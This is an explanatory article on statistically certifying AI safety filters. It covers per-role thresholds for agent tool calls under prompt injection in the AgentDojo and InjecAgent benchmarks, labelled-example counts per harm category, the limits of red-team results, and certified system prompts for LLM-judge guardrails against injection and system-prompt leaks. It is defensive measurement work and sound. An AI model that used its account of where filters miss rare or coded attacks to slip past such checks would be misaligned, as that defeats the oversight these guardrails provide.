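The alternative is a single budget for everything an agent does. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile apps, uses one. Its user might limit harmful actions that go ahead to 1% on average. Rahman and colleagues prove that a system that learns only from such overall losses can't protect a rare role except by tightening the whole budget in proportion to the role's share. They construct two situations with the same scores and overall losses. In one, all the violations are in the rare role, and in the other none are, but the system has to treat both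 alike.

The tests used recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, under attack in two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, GPT-4o's target fields were violated 10.5% of the time under a 10% overall budget, compared with 0% under separate thresholds. In InjecAgent, only 2.9% of all fields were violated under the same overall budget, but these included every attacked target field. With separate thresholds, no target fields were violated.

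The AgentDojo comparison exaggerates the difference. The separate thresholds had a 1% budget for target fields, while the overall budget was 10%, and the 10.5% comes from a single split of the data. Another table in the paper gives an average of 5.0% over 20 splits for GPT-4o with the same overall budget. The zeros are also less certain than they look, since the 95% upper limit on the true rate was as high as 2.1%, above the 1% budget.

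In a fairer comparison, several single-threshold methods, including some that gave more weight to dangerous or rare roles, were calibrated to the same 1% budget for target fields. Each single-threshold method either exceeded the budget, with violation rates of up to 21.2%, or left one of the models able to complete only 0.4% of its tasks. Separate thresholds kept violation rates between 0.0% and 0.3%, and the models completed 9.4% to 14.9% of their tasks.

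These completion rates are low, and the study's main comparison shows how much usefulness the agents lost. The fixed-threshold method used for comparison is modelled on PACT, an earlier defense that tracks where each argument came from.

| Defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, rejecting suspicious calls | Tasks completed, restoring trusted values | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
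| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One overall budget | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed-threshold rival | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate thresholds by role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Separate thresholds stopped the 2.1% of attacks that the rival missed, but task completion was 9.9%, compared with 27.2% for the rival. The loss was smaller when the system replaced a suspicious value with a trusted one, such as the account number the user had given. A harmful-request filter has no trusted version of a prompt to substitute, so 9.9% is the more relevant figure. Both completion rates are estimates from recorded runs, in which an agent couldn't try another way to finish its task after a block.

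Most of the gain came from separating the roles. In eight tests with new attacks or different models, fixed thresholds for each role stayed within a 2% budget every time without conformal correction, as did conformal thresholds for each role. A single conformal threshold for all roles stayed within the budget in only 57.5% of cases. The correction did help after recalibration on the new data, raising the success rate of separate thresholds from 89.4% to 97.5%.

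The study certifies the roles of arguments in an agent's actions rather than categories of prompts. Its problem is easier in one important way, because a tool call names its arguments. The system can usually tell whether a field is a recipient or the body of an email, whereas a prompt filter has to guess the category. Rahman and colleagues also added errors to the role labels, which is roughly equivalent to routing requests by a predicted category. Violations of target fields rose to 1.9% at an error rate of 10% and to 4.5% at 30%.

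The certified rate is the fraction of all fields with a given role that are both violated and allowed, so unlike a miss rate, it falls when attacks are rare. In the AgentDojo data, attackers had tried to change between 85% and 94% of target fields, so the distinction hardly mattered. If they attacked only 1% of target fields, a 1% budget could be met even if every attack succeeded. The paper's remedy is to calibrate only on attacked fields, which corresponds to calibrating a filter only on harmful prompts.

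Credentials, such as passwords, were the hardest role to certify. Each model had 145 to 531 calibration examples for target fields, enough for a 1% budget, but only 0 to 22 for credentials, depending on the model and the split. With n_r calibration examples for a role, the lowest budget the formula can certify is 1/(n_r + 1). For credentials, this averaged 6.7% for the model with the most examples and 63.6% for the model with the fewest. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands and certified the three roles together at 1%. They observed no credential violations, but the certificate limits only the average over the pooled group, which is mostly targets and commands.

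They also wanted a certificate that holds for every group at once with 95% probability over the calibration data, instead of on average. To get it, they replace the formula with an exact upper confidence limit for each group and divide the 5% failure probability among the groups. They estimate that certifying credentials alone at 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 examples. All six models together had about 91, enough to certify about 3%.

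## How many labelled examples does each category need?

To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% for weapons requests, an operator needs at least 99 labelled weapons prompts if the guarantee only has to hold on average over calibration sets. To be 95% sure that the threshold the filter actually uses meets the 1% limit, the operator needs at least 299. Every category needs its own examples, and the main difficulty is usually finding enough prompts for rare categories.

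### What the average guarantee leaves to chance

The threshold for a category is its r_k-th lowest calibration score, where r_k is α(n_k + 1) rounded down, α is the target error rate and n_k is the number of labelled calibration prompts in the category. Since r_k must be at least 1, the lowest possible target is 1/(n_k + 1). This limit kept Rahman and colleagues from certifying the credential role separately. Targets of 5%, 1% and 0.1% need at least 19, 99 and 999 prompts.

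With only 99 prompts and a 1% target, the single lowest-scoring prompt determines the threshold. The guarantee limits the average miss rate over all possible draws of 99 prompts, so the miss rate from the operator's one draw can exceed 1%.

The miss rate for a single draw has a known distribution if the prompts are independent draws and no scores tie. Replace each prompt's score with the fraction of the category's requests that score lower. These fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, however good or bad the classifier is. The filter's miss rate is the fraction for the prompt that sets the threshold, so it is the r_k-th smallest of n_k uniform random numbers. Such a number follows a Beta distribution:

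miss rate ~ Beta(r_k, n_k + 1 − r_k).

Coverage is one minus the miss rate, so it follows Beta(n_k + 1 − r_k, r_k), a result that Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vovk. The average miss rate is r_k/(n_k + 1), which matches the rank argument. The table shows how far the miss rates for individual calibration sets differ from that average when the target is 5%.

| Calibration prompts in the category | Threshold | Middle 90% of miss rates | Chance that the miss rate exceeds 5% |
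|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Lowest score | 0.3% to 14.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 5th lowest | 2.0% to 8.9% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 50th lowest | 3.9% to 6.2% | 48% |

More calibration data makes the miss rate less likely to exceed the target by a lot, but not less likely to exceed it at all. With a large calibration set, the miss rate is close to the target and about equally likely to be above or below it.

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. An operator following this advice for twelve hazards needs 12,000 prompts. Stricter targets leave more uncertainty relative to the target miss rate. With 1,000 prompts and a target miss rate of 1%, the middle 90% of actual miss rates runs from about 0.5% to 1.6%.

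Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, object to the average guarantee on these grounds. They work on engineering models that need separate error bounds for different parts of an aircraft. Some parts have very little data, much like rare harm categories. They propose a guarantee about the single predictor in use and show that it approaches the average guarantee as the calibration set grows.

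### Counting some misses as worse than others

An operator may care more about a detailed request for weapons instructions than about a vague one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the average guarantee from plain misses to any bounded loss that never increases as the filter becomes stricter. The operator picks the highest threshold for which

(total calibration loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

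where B is the largest possible loss. If every miss counts as 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule with the same floor.

Weighting misses by severity raises the minimum number of examples needed. Suppose a missed detailed request counts as 10 and a missed vague one as 1. Keeping the average loss to 0.1 then takes at least 99 examples, compared with 9 if every miss counts as 1.

This guarantee still applies only to the average. In a test on medical images with 1,000 calibration examples and a 10% target, the fraction of tumor pixels missed averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must have exceeded 10%, although part of the spread is sampling noise in the test set.

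The restriction on losses also excludes measures such as the share of blocked requests that are harmless, which can rise or fall as the threshold changes. The paper proves that its rule can fail by almost any amount for such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees for them, and for systems with several adjustable settings.

### Certifying the threshold in use

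A certificate is a claim about the threshold the operator deploys, with a failure probability δ that the operator chooses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) obtain such claims in *Learn then Test* by hypothesis testing. For each possible threshold, they test whether they can reject the hypothesis that the miss rate exceeds α.

Suppose the filter misses m of a category's n_k prompts at some threshold. If the true miss rate were above α, the probability of seeing m misses or fewer would be at most

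P(Bin(n_k, α) ≤ m),

where Bin(n_k, α) is the number of misses in n_k independent trials that each have probability α. If this is no more than δ, the operator can certify the threshold.

With no misses, the probability is (1 − α)^n_k. Setting it to at most δ and taking logarithms gives

n_k ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For a 1% target and a δ of 5%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the category needs 299 prompts. The next table uses the same δ.

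| Target | Average guarantee | Certificate, no misses | Certificate, one miss | Twelve separate certificates, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 | 107 each |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 | 546 each |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 5,478 each |

The operator can use the same prompts to choose the threshold and to certify it. Trying many thresholds would normally increase the chance that a bad one passes by luck. *Learn then Test* avoids this with fixed sequence testing, in which the operator starts at the lowest threshold, raises it step by step, and stops at the first failure. The miss rate never falls as the threshold rises, so a bad threshold can be certified only if the first bad one passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

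The result is the conformal rule with a lower rank. With a 5% target and 100 prompts, the threshold drops from the 5th lowest score to the 2nd lowest, and the filter misses 2.0% of harmful requests on average. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold drops from the 50th lowest to the 39th, and the filter misses 3.9%. The smaller calibration set makes the filter much stricter than the target requires, so it blocks more harmless requests. It is therefore worth collecting more than the minimum number of examples.

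The Clopper–Pearson bound expresses the same calculation as an upper limit on the miss rate, the highest rate at which m or fewer misses would still have probability at least δ. With no misses among 299 prompts, the limit is just under 1%. One miss raises it to 1.58%, and getting it back under 1% requires at least 473 prompts with no further misses. With 1,000 prompts, the filter can miss at most four, a measured miss rate of 0.4%, and still be certified at 1%.

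These exact counts are far lower than those from some textbook inequalities. Vovk's simple recipe requires more than ln(1/δ)/(2α²) examples, or nearly 15,000 for a 1% target. Vovk's more precise result uses the binomial distribution directly and agrees with the table.

If the operator can't adjust the threshold, perhaps because it is fixed in a commercial product, 299 prompts are often too few. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. To have an 80% chance of being certified, it must be tested on about 1,940 prompts, with up to 12 misses allowed.

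Certificates also need a stronger assumption than the average guarantee does. The calibration prompts have to be independent draws, not just exchangeable, according to the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues. If an operator calibrates on 999 prompts from a shuffled log of 1,000, the average guarantee holds for the last one. But the miss rate on that single prompt is either 0% or 100%, and the operator can't use the other 999 to certify that it is below 5%.

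### Certifying twelve categories

If each of twelve certificates has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and the calibration sets are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 46%. The Bonferroni correction limits that chance to 5% by giving each certificate a δ of 5%/12, or about 0.42%.

At a 1% target, the correction raises the minimum from 299 prompts per category to 546, or from 3,588 to 6,552 across all 12 categories. The minimum grows slowly with the number of categories, and a hundred categories would need only 757 prompts each. Using the independence between calibration sets reduces the minimum only slightly, from 546 to 543.

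The correction is necessary when each category has its own score and threshold, but not when the filter uses one score and one threshold for everything. *Learn then Test* shows that a single claim about several error rates needs no correction if every rate has to pass its own test. Suppose the claim is that all twelve miss rates are below 1%. If it is false, at least one category has a miss rate of 1% or more, and that category had at most a 5% chance of passing its test.

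An operator with a single harm score can collect 299 prompts per category, use the lowest of all 3,588 scores as the threshold, and certify all twelve hazards together with 95% confidence. This saves 2,964 labelled prompts, but the worst-scored category still sets the threshold for every request, and the resulting false blocks may far outweigh that saving.

The AILuminate sets have 1,000 prompts per hazard, which is enough for twelve separate certificates at 1%, even with two misses in each category. Certificates at 0.1% would need more than five times as many prompts.

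### Finding the examples

If a category makes up one in 100,000 requests, a random sample needs about 30 million requests to yield 299 examples on average, and about 33 million for a 95% chance of at least that many. People would have to label every request in the sample, including those that an existing filter let through. At 30 seconds per request, 30 million labels would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work for one person.

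An operator can avoid most of this effort through targeted collection, either by paying experts to write 299 weapons prompts or by searching traffic for likely ones. The cost then depends on the number of examples and hardly at all on the category's share of traffic.

But the certificate then covers only the kind of request the operator collected. A keyword search finds requests that use obvious words, and a classifier probably scores those requests highly too, so the certified miss rate may understate how often the classifier misses coded requests. Commissioned prompts, like AILuminate's, have a similar problem.

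Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows formally that a clean test result places no limit on the real error rate without an assumption that links the test prompts to real requests, because the failures could all lie in a region that the test almost never samples. Kaur also found that prompts from two popular safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 prompts from real users. Most of those users were making ordinary requests, though, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

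Writers and language models often produce many prompts from one template, changing only a few words. The filter tends to catch or miss such prompts together, so each new variant adds little information. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is now the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A set of 299 prompts is then worth about 88 independent ones, enough to certify a miss rate of about 3.3% instead of 1%. If the filter always catches or misses a whole template together, 299 prompts from 12 templates are worth 12, and with no misses the limit is 22%.

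Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the binomial formula gives only a rough guide, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly. An operator could avoid much of the problem by using only one prompt from each template.

Sampling several responses per prompt raises a related difficulty. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

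### What a clean red-team result supports

Kaur applied the zero-miss calculation to eight suites of test prompts that developers use to support claims about model safety. These suites measure how often a model produces harmful output, but the same arithmetic applies to how often a filter misses a harmful request.

A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would have a 73.1% chance of giving no harmful responses to the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT suite, and a 59.4% chance with the 520 prompts in AdvBench. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and the largest suite in the analysis has 2,100.

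Kaur calls this a false-certification probability, which is fair only if someone takes the clean result to mean that the rate is below 0.1%. A clean result on 313 independent prompts supports a rate below 1%, and seven of the eight suites are large enough for that. Kaur also makes this point and argues against treating safety benchmarks as worthless. Finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, for example, limits the rate to 0.57% with 95% confidence.

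That limit is for a whole suite, so it has the same weakness as any average over categories. If the 313 prompts were divided equally among twelve hazards, each would have about 26, and a clean result would only give a limit of 10.9% for each hazard. Certifying a rate of 0.001% would take 299,572 prompts. Kaur considers 100,000 the most a test could feasibly use, and recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence for harms that rare.

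Comparing two versions of a system takes more data than certifying one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per version. An operator could therefore certify that a filter's miss rate for fraud is below 1% and still have far too few prompts to tell whether an update lowered that rate.

### Certifying a guardrail that gives no scores

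All the threshold methods need a score, and some of the strongest general-purpose models don't provide one. Claude's API doesn't return token probabilities, and OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026, *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*). If a model answers only "block" or "allow", the operator can still change its system prompt, the standing instructions that describe what to block. Jawad and colleagues search for a prompt that lets through as much harmless content as possible while keeping the missed-attack rate below a certified limit.

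The simpler procedure, CPS, has an automatic optimizer write 20 candidate system prompts from training data. It then counts the attacks each candidate misses in a separate certification set and calculates a Clopper–Pearson limit on the candidate's miss rate. CPS uses a Bonferroni correction for the 20 candidates because system prompts have no natural order from strict to permissive, so fixed sequence testing isn't an obvious option. Of the candidates that pass, it picks the one that allows the most harmless examples.

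CPS returns nothing if no candidate passes. The other procedure, CRISP, uses the certification results to write better candidates. In each of 20 rounds, it rewrites one certified prompt to allow more harmless content and one uncertified prompt to block more attacks. Reusing the certification results could easily invalidate the certificate, because the search might gradually fit the certification set. CRISP therefore checks each new candidate's training result against the certification data through a restricted procedure that reveals little more than whether the training result was too optimistic. The search stops once this procedure has revealed a set amount of information.

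The experiments used four datasets. Two contain prompt injections, which are hidden in outside content such as web text in BIPIA and typed directly by users in Deepset. The other two test whether a filter on a model's output can catch leaked system prompts and disclosures of private information. The certification sets had 903 attacks for BIPIA, 149 for Deepset, 140 for system prompt leaks and 889 for privacy disclosures. The failure probability was 10%.

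For prompt injection, Jawad and colleagues tested twelve settings, combining two models, three targets and two datasets. CPS certified a prompt in eight of them and CRISP in all twelve. On separate test data, every certified prompt missed fewer attacks than its target allowed. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on BIPIA, where the original system prompt missed 60% of attacks and blocked 10% of harmless texts.

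| Target | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: harmless texts blocked | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 16% | 2% | 42% |
| 20% | 12% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| 30% | 25% | 12% | 20% | 14% |

Over 50 random splits of BIPIA, the test miss rate of CRISP's certified prompts also never exceeded the target. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits at a 20% target and in all 50 at a 30% target. The miss rate averaged 9% and 15% respectively, about half the target, so the method is quite conservative.

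The small certification sets explain part of CPS's trouble at strict targets. With 149 attacks and a correction for 20 candidates, a system prompt can miss at most 5 attacks (3.4%) and still be certified at the 10% target, compared with 9 without the correction. With the correction, even a perfect score would certify only about 3.5%, so no prompt could be certified at a 1% target on that dataset.

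The certificate bounds only the overall missed-attack rate, so a certified guardrail could miss every attack of a rare kind, just as a filter with a pooled threshold could. Jawad and colleagues list policies with several categories as an open problem. The all-or-nothing test could extend CPS to these policies by certifying a system prompt only if it passes in every category. With 20 candidates, twelve categories, a 1% target and a 5% failure probability, this would require at least 597 attacks per category, or 7,164 in all, with no misses allowed.

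## What can be done for a category with too few examples?

A category with ten labelled prompts is too small to have its own threshold at a 5% target. An operator can borrow information from other categories to set the threshold, find or write more prompts, or decline to make a claim about the category. Borrowing often gives a sensible threshold but rarely a guarantee for the category itself.

### Grouping categories with similar scores

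Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, pool calibration data from classes that a model scores in similar ways. Their method, clustered conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Split the calibration data at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, summarize each class's nonconformity scores by a few quantiles, such as the median and the score that 90% of its examples fall below.
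3. Group classes with similar quantiles, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. In the second part, calibrate one cut-off per cluster on the examples of all its classes.
5. Give any class that is too rare to place in a cluster the pooled cut-off for all classes.

The rank argument guarantees coverage for each cluster as a whole, but it guarantees coverage for each class in the cluster only if all the classes have the same score distribution. If the distributions differ by at most ε at every cut-off, Ding and colleagues prove that each class's coverage is at least 1 − α − ε. For instance, with a 5% target and a difference of at most 3 percentage points, no category's miss rate would exceed 8%. But an operator can't estimate ε for a category without a fair number of examples from it.

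If the operator in the running example groups weapons (1% of harmful requests) with self-harm (9%) and calibrates on prompts in those proportions, weapons requests make up a tenth of the cluster. A 5% guarantee for the cluster therefore allows the filter to miss half of them. This is better than the pooled guarantee, which allows it to miss them all, but it is still weak. Rahman and colleagues accepted the same limitation when they pooled credentials with other roles.

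Ding and colleagues tested the method on four image collections with 100 to 1,000 classes, aiming for 90% coverage. The table shows results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The gap is the average distance, in percentage points, between a class's coverage and the target. The number in brackets is the average number of labels in a prediction set.

| Calibration examples per class (average) | One pooled cut-off | Separate cut-offs | Clustered cut-offs |
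|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 (1.9) | 7.7 (354.4) | 4.9 (2.5) |
| 20 | 5.2 (1.9) | 5.4 (23.0) | 3.9 (2.7) |
| 75 | 5.2 (1.9) | 2.8 (4.2) | 2.8 (2.7) |

"Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes" recommends a single pooled cut-off when most classes have fewer than about 10 examples, one cut-off per cluster of classes when most have around 20 to 75, and one per class once the rarest class has about 100. These figures come from experiments at a 90% coverage target, and stricter targets would need more examples.

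Clustering does little for the rarest categories. For error targets of 10% or less, the method places a class in a cluster only if the data used for clustering contains at least 1/α − 1 of its examples, which is also the minimum for a threshold of its own. Clustering can make a noisy threshold more stable, but it can't provide one for a category too small to have its own. With twelve categories, Ding and colleagues' rule of thumb would use only about 14% of the data for clustering, so at a 5% target a category would need about 138 prompts to join a cluster. Smaller categories would still get the pooled threshold, which is unreliable for them.

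### Moving the threshold part of the way

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* offers two compromises for its plant-identification app, where many species have hardly any calibration photos. One is a weighted average of the pooled cut-off and the class's own cut-off. If a class has too few examples to set its own cut-off, the method uses the highest possible score instead, which would put that species in every prediction set.

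Giving the pooled cut-off a small weight can make prediction sets much smaller. With separate cut-offs for 1,081 species, the average prediction set contained 780 species. A 1% weight on the pooled cut-off reduced that average to 7.6.

The method guarantees overall coverage of only 1 − 2α and gives no guarantee for any single class. A weighted average of two cut-offs is never stricter than both, so it can exclude the true label only if at least one of them would. Each cut-off excludes the true label with probability at most α, so the total is at most 2α. In the experiments, coverage stayed close to 1 − α.

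For a filter with scores from 0 to 1, a weapons category with too few prompts would have a threshold of 0, which blocks everything. An equally weighted average of this and the pooled threshold of 0.60 is 0.30. In the running example, catching 95% of weapons requests requires a threshold of 0.20, but an operator with ten prompts cannot tell whether 0.30 is too high or needlessly low.

The other compromise is to divide the probability that the model gives each class by that class's share of the training data, then calibrate one cut-off as usual. If the probabilities and shares were exact, no other method with the same average set size would have higher coverage, averaged with equal weight on each class. The overall guarantee of 1 − α still holds because the adjustment only redefines the score.

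With a 90% coverage target, the ordinary pooled method left 421 of the 1,081 species with coverage below 50%. The adjusted scores cut this to 180 but increased the average set size from 1.57 species to 2.57. Another version, which gives extra weight to 33 species at risk of extinction, raised their coverage, made the sets slightly larger and had no visible effect on the other species. An operator could give extra weight to the most serious harms in the same way.

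An unnecessary label in the app gives the user one more plant to look at, but in a filter it blocks a harmless request. Suppose a model gives a request a 50% probability of fraud and a 2% probability of weapons. If the training shares match those in the running example (70% fraud and 1% weapons), dividing by them gives 0.71 for fraud and 2.0 for weapons, so weapons now scores higher. But a harmless chemistry question with a 2% probability of weapons would have its weapons score raised by the same factor.

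Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, do something similar by penalizing the scores of common classes that the model ranks low for a given image. In one ImageNet test, this narrowed the coverage gap between common and rare classes from 2.18 to 1.11 points. The method again guarantees only overall coverage. Their theorem about the gap is weak because it shows only that some penalty setting doesn't widen the gap, and turning the penalty off would satisfy that.

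### Thresholds for categories with no examples

All these methods treat a class with no calibration data as a generic rare class. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, instead estimate a cut-off for it from the model's parameters. The last layer of an image classifier usually has one row of weights for each class, and the model tends to confuse classes whose rows lie close together. The method describes each class by nine numbers, including the length of its row, its distance from neighboring rows and a count of the class's examples. It then takes four steps:

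1. For each class with enough calibration data, calculate the difference between its own cut-off and the pooled one.
2. Fit a regression that predicts this difference from the nine numbers.
3. Predict the difference for every class, including those with no data, and shrink the predictions towards zero. In the main test, the method kept only a tenth of each.
4. Shift all the cut-offs by the same amount to restore overall coverage to its target.

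The shrinking is essential. Without it, a few badly predicted classes lowered the worst coverage by 58 points compared with the full method.

Octadion and colleagues deleted the calibration data for 300 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and measured the lowest coverage among those 300. Their method raised this minimum by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0) without changing the average set size. Correcting the cut-offs with the test labels, which no real operator could do, raised it by 14.0 points. None of eight existing methods, including clustering and interpolation, produced a gain distinguishable from zero.

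The evidence for the regression itself is weaker. Grouping classes by the same nine numbers gained 0.054 (interval −0.004 to 0.112), and the experiment didn't show a clear difference between the two methods. The improvement is also modest. In one split, coverage for the worst class rose from 65.8% to 69.1%, still far below the 90% target.

The formal guarantee covers only the population that supplied the calibration data. No method can extend it to classes without calibration data, except by including those classes in every prediction set.

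A harmful-request filter would face further obstacles. Octadion and colleagues require at least 11 labelled classes to fit the regression, so at most one of the twelve AILuminate hazards could lack data. The gain also disappeared at a 1% error target. Filters with a single harm score have no row of weights for each category, and neither do guard models that answer questions about a written policy.

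The test classes were also rare only in the calibration set. The model had trained on plenty of examples of each, so its rows of weights for those classes were accurate. When the researchers distorted those rows by as much as the rows for truly rare plants differ from the rest, the gain of 0.058 became a loss of 0.014.

Checking whether such a threshold works also takes data. With fewer than about 35 test examples per class, even thresholds corrected with the test labels showed no measurable improvement in worst-class coverage. The median plant species had three held-out photos. Among the 98 species with at least 75 held-out photos, the method produced a gain of 0.019.

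### When separate thresholds do harm

Giving a category its own threshold can go wrong when it has just enough examples to set one, as Rafe and Das (2026) show in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*. They predicted how 4,591 Americans answered a five-option question about the effects of AI, and divided the respondents into 12 groups by race and education. Each group had between 32 and 355 people in the calibration set. They set a coverage target of 90% and repeated the analysis over 100 random splits.

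With a pooled cut-off, coverage in the best-covered and worst-covered groups differed by 13.5 points in an average split. Using a separate cut-off for each group widened this gap to 14.7 points and made the prediction sets slightly larger. Shrinking each group's cut-off towards the pooled one, with more shrinkage for smaller groups, gave a gap of 13.3 points, but the shrunken cut-offs have no formal guarantee.

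In Rafe and Das's table of group averages, separate calibration narrowed the spread in coverage between groups, although they describe it as widening the spread and conclude that it isn't a dependable remedy for unequal coverage. Averaged over all 100 splits, coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% across groups with the pooled cut-off and from 89.7% to 93.5% with separate cut-offs. Coverage for Black college graduates, the worst-covered group under pooling, rose from 86.7% to 92.5%.

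Both results can be true because the guarantee is an average over calibration sets. Separate cut-offs corrected the persistent bias against some groups but added random error, and in any one split the added error outweighed the correction. An operator calibrates once and has to live with the result. (The gaps also include noise from the test sets. The smallest group had about 31 people in each, so a single person could change its coverage by 3 points, and some gap would appear even if every group's true coverage were 90%.)

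The face-photo study, *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, has a more extreme case. One of its 14 criteria, whether the person faces the camera, had only about 12 violations in the calibration set. With separate cut-offs and a 90% target, coverage of those violations averaged 92% over ten splits but ranged from 60% to 100%. The average matches theory, which predicts an expected error rate of 1/13, or 7.7%, with 12 examples. Theory also predicts that the true error rate will vary widely between calibration sets, from 0.4% to 22% across the middle 90% of them. Some of the observed range is measurement error, because the test sets were also small, with 13 violations in the main split.

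An operator who reads only the average would think the criterion was working well. A separate threshold based on so few examples is only a rough guess. If no one needs a guarantee for the category, shrinking its threshold towards the pooled one may work better.

### Writing or generating more prompts

The direct remedy is to get more examples, and a language model can generate thousands in an afternoon. This gives the category enough examples, but the guarantee then covers only requests like the generated ones. Prompts written by experts have the same limitation.

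Suppose an operator has 20 real weapons prompts, generates 280 more, and finds that the filter catches all 300. With 95% confidence, the miss rate for this mixture is below 1%. But only a fifteenth of the mixture is real, so the miss rate on real prompts could still be as high as 15%. The 20 real prompts alone limit it to 13.9%. So the generated prompts add almost nothing to what the operator can claim about real requests, unless there is separate evidence that the filter scores the two kinds alike.

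Generated data can also contain regularities that make a classifier look better than it is. The face-photo study used synthetic images that each violated exactly one criterion, so the classifier could treat a violation of one criterion as evidence that the photo met the others. It cut false alarms by 67% when given all 14 checks, but by only 26% when given just the relevant check and some general measurements. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the design of the dataset and don't claim that the results hold outside it. Prompts from a single language model could mislead in a similar way, for instance if the model phrases every weapons request as a polite question.

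Generated prompts are more useful for training than for calibration. Training usually uses most of a rare category's examples, leaving few for calibration. An operator with 60 real weapons prompts could train on generated ones and keep all 60 for calibration, just enough to certify a miss rate of at most 5% if the classifier catches every one. The generated prompts must not be based on those 60, or the classifier would in effect train on its own calibration set.

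### Declining to certify

An operator can still certify a threshold set by clustering, interpolation or generated prompts if it passes a test on fresh, real prompts from the category. If there are too few prompts for that test, the operator can deploy the threshold without claiming a miss rate for it.

Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, build this choice into a system that recommends actions from medical images. The error they want to limit is a harmful action in a severe case, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma. They use one part of the calibration data to construct a list of candidate policies and the rest to test them. For each policy, they calculate an upper confidence limit on the rate of such errors, both overall and for each severe disease, and correct for the number of tests. The outcome is one of three:

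- **Certify:** the upper limit is within the target. (The overall certificate also requires the prediction sets to meet a coverage target.)
- **Report:** no policy passes the overall test, so the system picks a fallback and describes its observed performance, with a label that makes clear this isn't a guarantee.
- **Refuse:** the upper limit for a particular disease is above the target, so the system withholds the claim about that disease. Any overall certificate remains valid.

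In a collection of skin-lesion images, the system made no harmful recommendation in 42 test cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. But the upper limit on its error rate was 21.6%, so Li and Yu did not certify that the rate was below 5%. They did certify this for melanoma, which had 302 cases and an upper limit of 4.88%.

Much of the 21.6% comes from testing 336 candidate policies. With only one policy and one claim, the limit for 42 cases would have been 6.9%, which is still too high. In another dataset of chest X-rays, certifying a 1% error rate would have required at least 1,233 severe cases with 2,394 candidates, or 459 with a single candidate chosen beforehand, but only 366 were available. None of the three datasets in the study supported a claim at 1%.

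A filter operator could use the same scheme for harm categories. In the invented example below, the operator fixes one threshold in advance, tests it on 1,000 randomly drawn harmful requests, and collects extra prompts for some categories. We assume the extra prompts resemble real requests. The operator makes five claims and allows each a 1% probability of failure, for a total of 5%.

| Requests | Tested | Missed | Upper limit on miss rate | Claim: at most 5% | Claim: at most 1% |
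|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests | 1,000 | 9 | 1.9% | Certify | Report |
| Fraud | 900 | 2 | 0.93% | Certify | Certify |
| Hate | 200 | 1 | 3.3% | Certify | Refuse |
| Self-harm | 400 | 34 | 12.3% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Weapons | 40 | 0 | 10.9% | Refuse | Refuse |

The overall miss rate gets "report" at the 1% target because the observed rate, 0.9%, is below 1% but the upper limit isn't. The operator can publish the 0.9% as a measurement. Li and Yu's scheme can only certify or refuse a category's claim, though they still publish the observed error rates.

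The claim fails for self-harm and weapons for different reasons. The filter missed 8.5% of the self-harm prompts. If its true miss rate were 5%, so many misses would have only about a 0.2% chance of occurring, so the operator has good evidence that the filter fails the target and should lower the threshold or retrain the model. The filter missed none of the weapons prompts, but 40 prompts are too few to support the claim. Fifty more with no misses would bring the upper limit on the miss rate just under 5%. The operator would have to fix that number in advance, because adding prompts and retesting until the claim passes would raise the failure probability above 1%.

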